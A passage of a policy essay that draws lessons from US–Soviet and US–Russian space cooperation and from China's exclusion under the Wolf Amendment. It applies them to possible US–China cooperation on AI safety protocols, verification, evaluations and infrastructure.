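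The United States is scheduled to return people to the Moon two years before China gets there, but its schedule is not very reliable. NASA first aimed for 2024 and has postponed the landing repeatedly. It is paying SpaceX and Blue Origin to build landers, and CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* reports that it will not choose between them until tests make the choice obvious. Jared Isaacman, the head of NASA, called the contest far closer than the race with the Soviets in Newsweek's *NASA Chief Warns China Is Closing Gap in ‘New Space Race’*. Bridenstine expects the next people on the Moon to be Chinese.

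In late 2026 the United States still leads in crewed flight towards the Moon, reusable rockets and satellite production. China has the newer space station and the only samples from the far side of the Moon. It has become a major space power during the fifteen years of the ban, but critics and defenders of the ban disagree about how it affected China's rise.

### Whether the ban pushed China to go alone

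Hart argues that keeping China out of the ISS strengthened its resolve to build its own station. Good evidence for this would be Chinese records or budgets showing that leaders added or sped up projects because of American exclusion. It would also help to know whether those leaders would have settled for a share in someone else's station.

The known dates count against Hart. China formally began its human spaceflight programme, Project 921, on 21 September 1992, with a space station already planned. That was nearly two decades before the Wolf Amendment and six years before assembly of the ISS began. Tiangong-1 reached orbit within months of the ban, too soon for engineers to have designed and built it in response. Hung, who opposes exclusion, concludes that the ban neither stopped nor started China's station, though he allows that humiliation may have contributed.

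The 1992 plan does not settle what China would have done with a place on the ISS. China might still have built Tiangong, perhaps later or with different partners. In October 2007 a Chinese vice minister said his country wanted to take part in the ISS, so Beijing apparently saw no conflict between joining that station and building its own. Hung treats the ban as America's rejection of this request. But the clause does not mention the ISS, and China had already waited more than three years without becoming a partner when the ban passed. American exclusion therefore began before the Wolf Amendment.

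Exclusion may have had more effect on who works with China. Todd Harrison of the Center for Strategic and International Studies warned in 2019 that it could encourage Beijing to build a rival coalition. In March 2021 China and Russia announced plans for a station on the moon, and China now leads a group of countries working on a research base there. To blame the ban for this, critics would have to show that some of those countries would otherwise have joined the American programme, and Russia had its own reasons to look for another partner.

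### Whether it failed to slow China down

Harrison also said that excluding China "has not slowed its rise as a space power". China's achievements alone do not prove this, because a programme can advance quickly and still move more slowly than it would have with help. Critics of exclusion need an estimate of how much time and money access to NASA would have saved China. NASA's figure of $750 million for the shuttle data is such an estimate, but neither side offers one for China.

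My best reading of the Soviet evidence would be that the effect was small.

The ban stops China from gaining American know-how through official work with NASA. But China can still read what NASA publishes, as the Soviets did, and those publications are the largest source of that know-how.

Cheng replies to critics that it is "a fool's errand" to judge the ban by China's progress, because he doubts that any American policy could have discouraged China's leaders. Hart agrees with him. China's leaders have backed the space programme since Mao Zedong declared in 1958 that the country should make satellites.

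Cheng may concede too much here. The analysts of 1984 thought the West could make Soviet ambitions more expensive, though they did not expect to end them either. Soviet designers chose their technology early, so delays and doubts about what they could get from abroad might force them to spend more, accept a weaker system or finish late. A similar approach could work against China only if Chinese designers depend on foreign technology in the same way, but Cheng thinks China's own space industry is growing rapidly.

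Defenders have a better answer, which is that the ban is meant to avoid helping China. Wolf told an interviewer that in any cooperation "they take from us, not that we take from them". The clause's wording supports this reading, since neither of its certification tests concerns how fast China advances. Cheng adds that the United States still has sanctions dating from the Tiananmen massacre of 1989, and that few people want to lift them merely because China's conduct has not improved.

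This answers the charge that the ban failed, but it also means defenders cannot count Chinese delays as a success. They have to show that the ban kept something valuable from leaking. Wolf's remark is also out of date, since American scientists now want lunar samples that only China has.

### Whether it prevented leaks

The ban closed off one route for leaks by keeping engineers from meeting, but it is harder to know what they would have given away. To find out, investigators would need to list the projects that NASA turned down or never proposed and judge what technology each would have exposed. They could also compare NASA with agencies that the ban does not cover, such as the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which has often worked with Chinese counterparts on weather data and space weather. If NOAA lost no more sensitive technology than NASA did, the ban would look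 less necessary.

The thefts that defenders cite do not fill this gap. The 1990s scandals involved companies, and the 2019 smuggling case happened while the ban was in force. Export law covers both kinds of case, and the Wolf Amendment would not have stopped either. The Select Committee's findings, if correct, suggest that researchers often ignored the ban even where it applied.

A rival that is shut out may also turn to the excluding country's partners. The analysts of 1984 observed that after the United States ended an exchange of planetary data with the Soviets, Moscow sought closer ties with the European Space Agency and encouraged American scientists to keep in touch through West Europeans. The analysts also thought American technology was easier to collect in Western Europe and Japan than in the United States. China has similar options, so some of what the ban stops it from getting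 through joint projects with NASA may reach it through America's partners.

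## The view that politics decides: US–Soviet and US–Russian cooperation from the 1960s to today

Dean Cheng objects to China as a partner, but one of his arguments would apply to any rival. He thinks governments cooperate in space after their relations have improved, so even a well-designed project cannot bring about the improvement. At the November 2025 debate covered by The Space Review, he called space cooperation a lagging indicator and said that Apollo–Soyuz "was a product of détente", the easing of US–Soviet tension that peaked in the early and mid-1970s.

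Others share this view. Scott Pace, a former executive secretary of the National Space Council, said at the same event that the level of cooperation with China would depend on the overall relationship. In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that joint work with the Soviets had tended to follow the course of overall relations. Russian officials sometimes say much the same. After meeting NASA's acting head in mid-2025, Dmitry Bakanov, head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, said that the leaders of both countries would have to approve new joint work (Isachenkov, 2025).

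Clayton Swope disputes Cheng's history. In his anniversary essay for CSIS, he traced the mission to nearly two decades of work by officials and scientists, who kept pursuing the idea through the Cuban missile crisis. He wrote that the mission was "neither a product of détente" nor an independent effort to lower tensions.

The answer depends partly on when détente began. Engineers started talks on docking in October 1970, and President Nixon signed the agreement for the flight at the Moscow summit in May 1972. If détente began at the summit, the talks came first and Swope is right. But the two governments had signed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 and begun talks on limiting their own in 1969. The Office of Technology Assessment counts these as the start of the thaw, so by its account the docking talks came about a year after the thaw began, as Cheng would expect. The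 groundwork Swope describes did exist, but much of it was American offers that the Soviets turned down.

If politics decides, cooperation should rise and fall with relations, and a project's design should make little difference.

| Change in relations | What happened in space | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet leaders adopt a policy of cooperation, October 1961 | First agreement with NASA, 1962 | About a year |
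| Treaty banning most nuclear tests, August 1963 | Soviets do not take up Kennedy's offer of a joint Moon landing | No effect |
| Arms talks begin, November 1969 | Docking talks, October 1970 | 11 months |
| Dispute over human rights, 1977–78 | United States postpones Shuttle–Salyut talks, 1978 | Months |
| Martial law in Poland, December 1981 | 1972 agreement lapses, May 1982 | 5 months |
| Mikhail Gorbachev takes power, March 1985 | New space agreement, April 1987 | 2 years |
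| Soviet Union dissolves, December 1991 | Russia joins the space station project, 1993 | About 2 years |
| Russia annexes Crimea, March 2014 | NASA stops most other contacts, but the station continues | Weeks |
| Russia invades Ukraine, February 2022 | Station continues | No effect |

Cooperation followed politics in most of these cases. Cheng's view is harder to reconcile with 1963, when relations improved but no cooperation followed, and with 2014 and 2022, when cooperation on the space station continued after relations collapsed.

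### The offers of the 1960s

In January 1961, days after taking office, President Kennedy invited the Soviet Union to work with the United States on weather forecasting, communications satellites and probes to Mars and Venus. A panel of advisers drew up specific projects, but the Soviet government showed no interest. Soviet officials maintained that the two countries had to settle other issues first, especially disarmament.

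The Soviet position softened in October 1961, after a crisis over Berlin and a break with China's Communist Party. The following February, when John Glenn became the first American to orbit the Earth, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to Kennedy suggesting closer cooperation. Hugh Dryden of NASA and Anatoly Blagonravov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences then negotiated the first agreement, which covered weather satellites, the Earth's magnetic field and communications experiments. The two governments opened a dedicated line for weather data between Washington and Moscow, nicknamed the "cold line".

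The results were disappointing. Soviet weather data arrived late and was poorer than the Americans expected. The Soviets received test signals through an American satellite but declined to transmit any. The Office of Technology Assessment attributed this partly to weak Soviet equipment, so bad relations were not the only obstacle.

On 20 September 1963 Kennedy made a much larger offer. He told the United Nations that the two countries should consider going to the Moon together, and asked why they should duplicate so much research, construction and spending. That November he ordered a study of what the United States could propose. He was assassinated ten days later, and NASA's head, James Webb, sent the study's results to President Johnson in January 1964.

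Webb (1964), in *US-USSR Cooperation in Space Research Programs*, wanted well-defined and comparable obligations on both sides, and full protection for military secrets. He also ruled out any project that would make the United States dependent on Soviet performance. He preferred to approach the Soviets in stages:

1. Both sides carry out what they have already promised.
2. They exchange results from past crewed flights, which the Americans can partly check against other sources.
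3. They describe their lunar programmes in outline.
4. They compare plans closely enough to find duplication and possible joint projects.

Webb expected no significant security problem before the fourth stage. The United States had already published much of what it would share, while the Soviets would have to reveal new information early on. If they refused, he was willing to go straight to specific proposals. The study assessed about fifteen such proposals.

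| Proposal | Webb's judgement |
|---|---|
| Measure radiation and tiny meteoroids between Earth and the Moon | Among the most realistic, though Soviet scientists had recently refused to explain their instruments |
| Survey the lunar surface and choose landing sites | Useful, but whoever is ahead may want to keep the findings |
| Agree on signals for recovering crews who land in the wrong place | Very small risk, and possibly popular |
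| Train and fly each other's astronauts | Attractive, because the Soviet programme is so secret, but perhaps politically premature |
| Build common docking hardware for rescues in space | Exposes guidance systems and rendezvous techniques |
| Launch an American spacecraft on a Soviet rocket | Requires each side to learn almost everything important about the other's system |

In *Life* magazine, an engineer named Thomas Turner had suggested a way round the last problem. An American lunar lander and a large Soviet spacecraft would take off separately and dock in Earth orbit. The Soviet craft would carry the lander to the Moon, and one person from each country would go down to the surface. According to Turner, the two sides would need only common docking hardware and an agreement on communications. This was an early version of the argument for a narrow interface. Webb rejected the plan mainly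 because neither country could then reach the Moon alone, so either could ruin the other's programme by withdrawing.

Webb's judgement on docking hardware is good evidence for Cheng's view. In 1964 Webb thought that neither side would find a common docking mechanism attractive, but in 1970 his successor proposed one and the Soviets agreed to discuss it. Webb had already written that most of the limits on his proposals came from the general state of US–Soviet relations, and that a change in relations might make any of the proposals realistic.

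Relations had become friendlier, but Soviet interests in space had also changed. In 1964 the Soviet Union decided on a crash programme to land its own crew on the Moon, which left it little reason to cooperate on a landing. By 1970 the Americans had landed first. The Soviets had also failed to dock spacecraft in 1968 and apparently again in 1969, so they may have wanted technical help. The Office of Technology Assessment could not establish which motive mattered most.

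### How the Shuttle–Salyut plan stopped

In May 1977, the two governments renewed the 1972 agreement for five years. That month, NASA and the Soviet Academy also agreed to study a flight in which an American space shuttle would visit a Soviet Salyut station. The two craft suited each other well because crews could live on a Salyut for months, while the shuttle could bring people and heavy supplies but could not stay in orbit for long.

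*Soviet Attitude Toward International Cooperation in Space*, Whelan's study for the US Senate, describes how far the planning went. Officials assumed the first flight would take place in 1981. At a meeting in Moscow in November 1977, the Soviets presented 11 proposals, and the two sides agreed to meet again in the United States the following April. NASA was cautious about the science. Noel Hinners, who ran its space science programme, told Congress that each side should supply about half the resources and that the experiments would have to be as good as those on NASA's other missions.

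The April meeting never happened. The US government asked to postpone it so that its agencies could review the plan, and did not set a new date. By then the Carter administration was in a dispute with Moscow over human rights. The White House also doubted that the United States should appear as a partner in another costly spectacle.

By Whelan's own account, the talks had been dormant for more than a year when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, though he treats the invasion as the turning point. Alexei Leonov, who had commanded the Soyuz in 1975, blamed shuttle delays as well as politics. The delays would have postponed the flight, but they do not explain why the planners stopped meeting. This episode supports Cheng more clearly than Apollo–Soyuz does, because the proposed flight had a stronger scientific case and still never took place.

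In 1981 the Reagan administration told Congress that it was preserving the framework of its scientific agreements with Moscow so that exchanges could grow if relations improved. That December, Poland's communist government declared martial law to suppress the Solidarity trade union. The administration held Moscow partly responsible, and as one of its sanctions it let the 1972 space agreement expire in May 1982. The joint working groups dissolved and the two sides started no new projects.

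### What survived the lapse

Some joint work continued, and the surviving projects had features that made them easier to keep.

The Soviets flew animals on uncrewed satellites to study how living things respond to space, and had carried American experiments on these flights since 1975. In 1983, Cosmos 1514, a flight with primates, carried four American medical devices. NASA and the Academy had planned this before the agreement lapsed, and went ahead with it under their own arrangements. American specialists brought self-contained packages to Moscow and explained how to look after them, but could not attend the launch or recovery. The United States badly needed such data because it had flown no astronauts between 1975 and 1981, while Soviet crews were spending long periods in orbit. The work also drew little public attention, so it gave Moscow less prestige than a joint crewed flight would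 have.

The two VEGA probes that the Soviet Union launched in December 1984 carried three American experiments to Venus and Halley's Comet, all supplied through third countries. John Simpson of the University of Chicago designed a counter for comet dust, which travelled inside a German package. The other two experiments, one for studying Venus and one for analysing gas from the comet, went by way of Hungary. NASA had no agreement with Interkosmos, the Soviet body for international space projects, and Moscow did not officially acknowledge the American participation. Neither government therefore had to present the project as cooperation.

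COSPAS–SARSAT, a search-and-rescue system, grew after the 1972 agreement lapsed. It locates ships and aircraft in distress by their emergency radio beacons. As a satellite passes overhead, the frequency it receives from a beacon shifts, like the pitch of a passing ambulance's siren. A ground station uses the shift to locate the beacon and alerts the nearest rescue service. The United States, Canada, France and the Soviet Union had agreed on the project in 1979, and the first Soviet satellite for it went into orbit in June 1982, a month after the lapse.

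The Soviets built one of the system's two networks, COSPAS, and the three Western countries built the other, SARSAT. Each was designed to work with the other's signals. The partners had to agree on radio frequencies and pass on alerts, but they exchanged no technology. Either network could have run alone, though rescuers would then have had fewer satellites and slower warnings.

Washington had a strong reason to stay in the project, because ending it would have hurt Western sailors and pilots more than Moscow. The American satellite failed in June 1984, and for months the system relied on Soviet ones. By April 1985 the system had helped save about 374 people, none of them from the Soviet bloc, because Soviet ships and aircraft did not routinely carry the beacons.

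These cases suggest that a project's design does make a difference. Self-contained experiments, third-country partners and parallel networks all helped joint work continue through a period of poor relations. But the surviving projects had all begun before the lapse, and none was as visible as a crewed flight. Politics still decided whether the two countries could start a large project.

### Why Washington brought Russia into the station

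The first shuttle to dock with a Russian station reached Mir in June 1995, fourteen years after the date planned for Shuttle–Salyut. Much as in the 1977 plan, the shuttle delivered people and cargo to a station where crews could stay for months. Between the two plans, the Soviet Union had dissolved and the Cold War had ended. In 1993 the United States, which had been planning the ISS with Europe, Japan and Canada, also invited Russia to become a partner.

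Russia's experience with long spaceflights was one reason for the United States to cooperate with it. The Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* (1995) ranked the foreign policy gains equally with the technical ones. NASA planned to buy nearly $650 million of Russian goods and services between fiscal years 1994 and 1997, by far the largest transfer of American public money to Russia. American officials hoped the purchases would support Russia's move to a market economy.

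American officials also feared that unpaid Russian engineers would sell their skills to countries trying to build missiles. Contracts with NASA would keep at least some of them at home, working on civilian projects. The money also gave Moscow a reason to observe the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which governments limit exports of missiles and related technology. In July 1993, under American pressure, Russia agreed not to pass on the know-how behind rocket engines it was selling to India. Two months later, the United States and Russia announced their plan for a joint space station.

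Washington still guarded its own technology, but it now also worried about where Russian know-how might go next. Some Americans disliked paying an industry that had armed the Soviet Union, while others thought officials had done enough to keep the money in civilian work.

The controls on sharing data for the station resembled those of Apollo–Soyuz. Under their 1998 agreement, the partners would normally share the data needed for interfaces, integration and safety without special restrictions. A partner that had to share detailed design or manufacturing data could mark it and limit its use, and no partner had to break its own export laws.

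More significantly, NASA abandoned Webb's rule against depending on Moscow. Any delay to Russia's modules would hold up the whole station, and the Office of Technology Assessment warned that the United States had very little money to replace them. Zvezda, the Russian module that gave the station its first living quarters and main engines, reached orbit in July 2000, more than two years late, because the Russian government had underfunded its builders.

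### How mutual dependence protected the station

The dependence that delayed the station later made it hard to break up, because neither country could simply detach its half and carry on. Thin air at the station's altitude slowly drags it down, and Russian engines have provided most of the thrust to raise it again. The American side supplies most of the electricity and has the large gyroscopes that keep the station pointing the right way. Russian thrusters take over when the gyroscopes reach their limit.

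In 2014 the United States had another reason to keep working with Russia. It had retired the shuttle in 2011, so American astronauts could reach the station only on Soyuz. When Russia annexed Crimea, NASA suspended most contacts with the Russian government but exempted the station. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian deputy prime minister whom the United States had sanctioned, suggested that the Americans try reaching orbit with a trampoline. Russia kept selling them seats, which brought in money its space industry needed.

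SpaceX began carrying astronauts in 2020, so by the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 the United States no longer needed Soyuz to reach the station, but the physical ties between the station's two halves remained. In July 2022 the new head of Roscosmos, Yuri Borisov, said that Russia would leave after 2024, but Russia had no other station for its cosmonauts and stayed. That month, NASA and Roscosmos also agreed to exchange seats without payment. An American would fly on each Soyuz and a Russian on American craft, so that if either country had to ground its spacecraft, both halves of the station would still have someone trained to run them.

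Other partnerships with Russia were easier to end than the International Space Station. In 2022 the European Space Agency stopped working with Russia on a Mars rover mission, which it replanned with other partners, and Russia withdrew its launch teams from Europe's spaceport in French Guiana. Il Foglio's *Peace in space, earthly problems* (2026) describes the station as one of the few joint programmes that Washington and Moscow still run. The contrast suggests that the two countries kept working together on the station more because leaving would have been difficult than out of goodwill.

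Mutual dependence kept the station going but did not produce another project of similar size. High-level contacts also became rare. Bakanov's trip to Texas in mid-2025 was the first visit to the United States by a Russian space chief since 2018, according to The Moscow Times (2026). Cheng's argument therefore explains much of the period after 2014, but not why the station survived.

The partnership came under strain again in June 2026, when air leaks in the Russian part of the station grew worse. NASA told its astronauts to shelter in a docked SpaceX craft and prepare for a possible evacuation. At the time, NASA and Russia disagreed over how to repair the cracks, according to the South China Morning Post's *Astronauts take shelter as air leaks worsen on International Space Station* (2026). Billings's *Astronauts take shelter on the International Space Station due to air leaks* (2026) reported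 that the crew returned to normal work shortly afterwards.

In July Jared Isaacman became the first head of NASA since 2018 to attend a launch at Baikonur, the cosmodrome Russia leases in Kazakhstan. The Soyuz carried an American, Anil Menon, and two Russians. Bakanov announced that the two countries would operate the station through 2030, two years longer than they had agreed in 2025. Isaacman said they had also discussed technical standards that both could use on their own future stations, as The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026) reported. The agencies have since extended the seat exchange, according to Lenta.ru's *НАСА и «Роскосмос» продлили соглашение о перекрестных полетах на МКС* (2026). A NASA spokesman said in November that the exchange ensures the station has crews trained for critical maintenance and spacewalks. Menon had completed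 a spacewalk with a Canadian colleague a few days earlier.

The station's end date is still uncertain. In July, Interfax's *Russia, U.S. draft joint program to complete ISS project in late 2030* (2026) reported on a plan to bring it down at the end of 2030. But according to Turner's *NASA astronauts briefly shelter in 'safe haven' procedure following worsening leaks* (2026), NASA and Congress have been planning to keep it going until at least 2032, and Bakanov said in October that it might come down in 2031 or 2032. Once the station is gone, neither country will need the other to keep its crews in orbit. Shared standards would make future cooperation possible, but they would do little to deter either country from ending it.

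### What linkage achieved

Both superpowers practised linkage, making space cooperation depend on the other's conduct elsewhere. In the early 1960s the Soviets asked for disarmament before cooperation. In the mid-1980s they objected to President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence plan that would place some weapons in space. The United States linked cooperation to human rights, Afghanistan and Poland.

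There is little sign that either country changed its behaviour as a result. Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989, and the United States continued its missile defence research. The Office of Technology Assessment cites a National Academy of Sciences study that found little conclusive evidence that signing or ending scientific agreements had persuaded governments to change policy. The threat of ending cooperation may have been weakened further because past experience generally led the Soviets to expect the Americans to resume it before long.

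Few supporters of linkage claimed that it would change Soviet conduct. They wanted to protest against conduct they found abhorrent, and cancelling a joint project was stronger than a speech and safer than military action. The lapse of 1982 succeeded as a protest, and the United States lost little by it because it had already stopped most of the work. But a protest can hurt people it is meant to support. Loren Graham, a historian of Soviet science, argued in 1978 that dissident scientists were safer when they had contacts in the West, partly because Americans then heard about arrests and reacted.

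Offering cooperation as a reward seems to have worked better in 1993. Russia changed its deal with India when it badly needed money and partners, and Washington could offer both. But Washington also used several other incentives and threats, so cooperation on the station was not the only reason for the change.

The later history of the ISS shows that depending on a rival makes it harder to tie cooperation to the rival's behavior on other issues. In 2000 Congress barred most new payments to Russia for the station unless the president could certify that Moscow was acting against the spread of missile and weapons technology to Iran. Five years later, with the shuttle due to retire, Congress made an exception so that NASA could buy seats on Soyuz, because withholding the money would have kept American astronauts on the ground.

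Linkage also has a drawback that governments may not notice when they break off a project: "it is easier to kill cooperation than to restart it", as the Office of Technology Assessment concluded. By October 1984, when Reagan signed a resolution urging him to renew the lapsed agreement, his administration had already proposed a simulated rescue between a shuttle and a Salyut station. The Soviets had not officially answered by mid-1985, and the two governments did not sign a new agreement until 1987.

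People with experience of these projects, including some at NASA, told the Office of Technology Assessment that it was hard to keep broken ties repairable. James Morrison of NASA advised Congress in 1984 to let a major project finish once it had begun, unless relations were seriously disrupted. France avoided the problem by not dramatically interrupting its Soviet projects over political events. Its officials judged that the science and open communication with Moscow mattered more than a symbolic protest.

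## Which conditions allowed cooperation in space, and whether frontier AI meets them

Politics explains when most of the large US–Soviet projects began and ended. It explains less well why the ISS outlasted two collapses in relations, or why a satellite rescue system grew after the main space agreement had lapsed. The record suggests six conditions that may have helped: an interface that engineers could separate from the rest of the craft, shared technology that the rival already had, a way for each side to see what the other received, roughly equal gains in prestige, complementary strengths, and backing from leaders.

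The United States and China have never flown a joint crewed mission, so the last column of the table describes the docking and rescue work that Clayton Swope and Dan Hart propose.

| Condition | Apollo–Soyuz | ISS | US–China docking (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separable interface | Yes, mainly the docking ring and airlock | Partly: partners shared interface data, but neither half can easily run alone | Yes for the ring, less so for the approach |
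| Rival already has the technology | Largely: both could dock their own craft | Largely: Russia had more experience with stations | Largely: China docks its own craft routinely |
| Each side sees what crosses | Mostly, though not what people learned in conversation | Mostly, through marked data and export law | Unknown: US law keeps the engineers apart |
| Even gains in standing | Yes, by careful arrangement | No: the United States led | Doubtful: China would gain recognition |
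| Complementary strengths | Weak: neither needed the other | Strong: Russian engines and experience, American money and electricity | Weak near Earth, perhaps stronger on the Moon |
| Backing from leaders | Yes | Yes at the start, weaker after 2014 | No: Congress keeps renewing the ban |
| Outcome | Flew in 1975 | Still flying | No project |

Two conditions, a separable interface and technology that the rival already has, are at least partly met in every column, so neither explains why Americans have flown with Russians but not with the Chinese. Both may still be necessary. The launches of American satellites on Chinese rockets in the 1990s come closest to a test of that, because the interface was narrow until satellite companies helped investigate rocket failures.

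Equal standing and complementary strengths vary across the three cases, but neither alone predicts whether the countries cooperated. The organisers of Apollo–Soyuz arranged equal standing for two countries that did not need each other. The United States clearly led the ISS, but Russia supplied things the station could not do without. Perhaps a project needs only one of these conditions, and US–China docking meets neither well, but three cases are too few to confirm that pattern.

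Of these conditions, only backing from leaders clearly matches the outcome. This is nearly a truism, since no government flies a joint mission against its own wishes, but the Shuttle–Salyut plan shows that other favorable conditions were not enough without it. The planners had the same partner as in 1975, recent experience of docking together and two craft that were much better suited to each other, yet the plan was dropped when the White House lost interest. Active backing seems necessary only for large, visible missions. Smaller projects seem to need only that leaders not forbid them. American instruments, for example, flew on the VEGA probes without any leader's endorsement.

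Other explanations fit equally well. China is a rising power and its army runs its astronaut programme, and there are too few cases to separate the effect of either fact from that of Congress's opposition. It seems safest to treat the other five conditions as making a project easier for a leader to approve.

### What could serve as an interface

Docking engineers knew roughly what they had to share because two spacecraft had to fit together. AI systems in different countries can run without connecting to each other, so governments would have to choose what to share. They could agree on a test method, including the questions and the scoring, then each test their own models at home and exchange only the results. They could exchange incident reports, which would require a common definition of an AI incident and rules about who tells whom. Or they could develop tools that let one side verify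 a particular claim by the other, such as how much computing power it used to train a model.

Verification is narrower than inspection. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with training data. Finding out what data went into a model is an assessment, while verification means confirming or refuting a developer's claim that it used a particular dataset. The paper's precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, under which members flew unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. They could use only certified sensors with a resolution agreed in advance, and the country below could inspect the aircraft before the flight or provide its own aircraft instead.

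Any of these would still reveal some information. NASA learned about Soviet spacecraft by asking about failures, and a rival would likewise learn from an incident report where a system is weak. A test for a dangerous ability gives anyone who wants that ability a score to aim for. Inspectors who enter a data centre to count chips may also notice how its owner guards it.

### Why model weights are not like a docking ring

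The first drawings of the Apollo–Soyuz contact surfaces filled four sheets. They would let an engineer build a matching ring but would not help build an Apollo spacecraft. A trained AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, are stored in a file. Anyone who copies that file has the whole model and can run it or train it further. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. Soviet designers usually needed five to ten years to field a weapon that used a new Western technology, but a thief with enough suitable chips could use a copied model almost immediately.

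A training method is knowledge, so it can spread without anyone stealing a file, and some useful techniques can be stated in a few words. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which significantly improved results on many tasks and required no new equipment. Developers have since built it into the standing instructions of some reasoning models. Other methods depend on long experience with data and very large training runs, which an engineer could not acquire on a short visit.

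Training or running the most capable models at scale takes large numbers of advanced chips, and the United States restricts their export to China. A stolen model is therefore less useful to a country short of chips. Chips are also the part of AI most like space hardware, because they are physical objects that take years of industrial experience to make.

A better docking ring did not make Soyuz a better missile, but sharing safety research can strengthen a rival's AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people judge a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. This can make the model less harmful, but it also makes it more useful, so a country that teaches its rival to do it well improves the rival's products too.

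American reviewers in the 1980s sometimes replaced a doubtful component with a less capable one. AI developers could similarly give a partner an older or smaller model for joint tests, but they would learn less about the newest systems, which worry people most.

### How much the rival already has

A good deal of AI knowledge and technology has already passed in both directions between the United States and China. American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign author. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research institute in China introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced the field. Developers also publish the weights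 of some models, called open-weight models, for anyone to download. The best Chinese models, many of them open-weight, are some months behind the best American ones.

Rivals therefore already have most published safety work, but not the newest training methods or unreleased weights. Excluding Chinese researchers protects these only to the extent that they can be kept secret. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including one by the philosopher Toby Ord on the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Ord argued that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory, key ideas about AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. If he is right, refusing to meet Chinese researchers would delay China less than it appears to.

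Most of the people who hold frontier AI secrets work for companies. NASA could tell its contractors what to show the Soviets, and a Soviet ministry could order its design bureaus to receive visitors. An AI company may refuse such instructions, and it may fear a competitor in the same city as much as one in China. The Wolf Amendment works by restricting public money, so a similar clause would have little effect on a company that pays for its own research.

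Commercial rivalry could help with secrecy. Unlike the satellite makers of the 1990s, whose satellites depended on Chinese rockets working, an American AI company has no reason to improve a Chinese competitor's model, so it shares the government's interest in secrecy. The same rivalry makes safety work harder. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), hostility between labs can raise the risk of a disaster, and collaboration would give each lab a stake in the others' safety. But a company has a motive to hide an embarrassing failure, and the US government cannot tell China about failures it does not know of.

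### Four research areas and four risks

Governments already have rules for research with foreign partners. Universities check names against sanctions lists and subjects against export control lists, and officials review foreign investments. Bucknall and colleagues object that few of these tools deal with the details of a particular technology. They propose asking four questions about any joint project in technical AI safety:

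- Could it advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones?
- Could it help the rival more than it helps the country in the lead?
- Could it expose secrets about something other than AI? A study of how AI might help hackers attack a country's networks, for example, could require detailed knowledge of those networks.
- Could the rival use its access to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor, a secret way in, in shared software?

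The concern that cooperation might help the rival more is the familiar worry about relative gains. Apollo–Soyuz offers no close parallel to the concern about advancing AI everywhere, because a better way to dock endangered nobody. If a joint project makes dangerous systems easier to build, both governments may end up worse off even if they gain equally. Bucknall and colleagues add that this could be a reason for a country not to do the research even alone.

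They then rated four areas of research where rivals already cooperate or prominent figures want them to. Protocols are written procedures and good practices, such as a company's rules for what to do when a model passes a danger threshold. Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research. Evaluations test what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

| Research area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
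|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols rank as the safest area for cooperation because writing them mostly means recording what everyone already knows. Neither side has to give the other access to its models. The main danger is that governments could shape the process to their own advantage, as states and companies have sometimes done with technical standards.

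Shared standards for protecting model weights would be similar to the Apollo–Soyuz docking ring. Developers could agree on these standards, including how security hardware should connect to the rest of a system, while each kept its own defences private. Countries have already done this with standards for cryptography. The exchange would still have to avoid revealing holes in existing security. Intelligence agencies might also dislike it, since better security for Chinese models would keep Americans out too.

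Verification is nearly as safe, if both sides limit it to facts they have agreed to check. Building the tools is riskier than using them. Designing a device that reports how a chip is used might require detailed knowledge of the chip, and a partner who helped design the device could hide a flaw in it and later use that flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also acknowledge that much of this technology is immature. Mathematical proofs that software meets its specification do not yet work for language models, and methods for checking the use of computing power are at an early stage.

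Evaluations carry more risk because the techniques testers use to draw out a model's best performance can also improve the model. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or hacking draw on secret expertise too. Bucknall and colleagues see less danger of exposing secrets in tests for false or biased content, and they think cooperation could be especially useful for testing models in several languages. Sharing infrastructure is risky because a computer cluster built for safety research can also be used to train a dangerous model, but shared testing software is much less sensitive.

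These ratings are careful judgements rather than measurements. Bucknall and colleagues did not aim to compare the benefits of cooperation in each area, and all 22 listed affiliations in North America or Western Europe. Chinese officials might rate the risks differently. For example, data centre inspections could look more threatening to a government that fears the inspectors are choosing targets.

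The ratings also show a trade-off between safety and learning. Protocols are safest because they contain little that is new, so governments could do a lot of safe work together and still learn almost nothing about each other's most dangerous systems.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Bucknall and colleagues in support of a slightly bolder list, which includes certain risk evaluations as well as verification and risk-management standards. It draws a comparison with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but share safety information. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious, suggesting that Washington may do better to avoid technical matters altogether and talk to China about risk management and incident reporting. All three support work on common procedures and differ mainly over how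 much technical detail cooperation can safely involve.

### What sharing nuclear locks required

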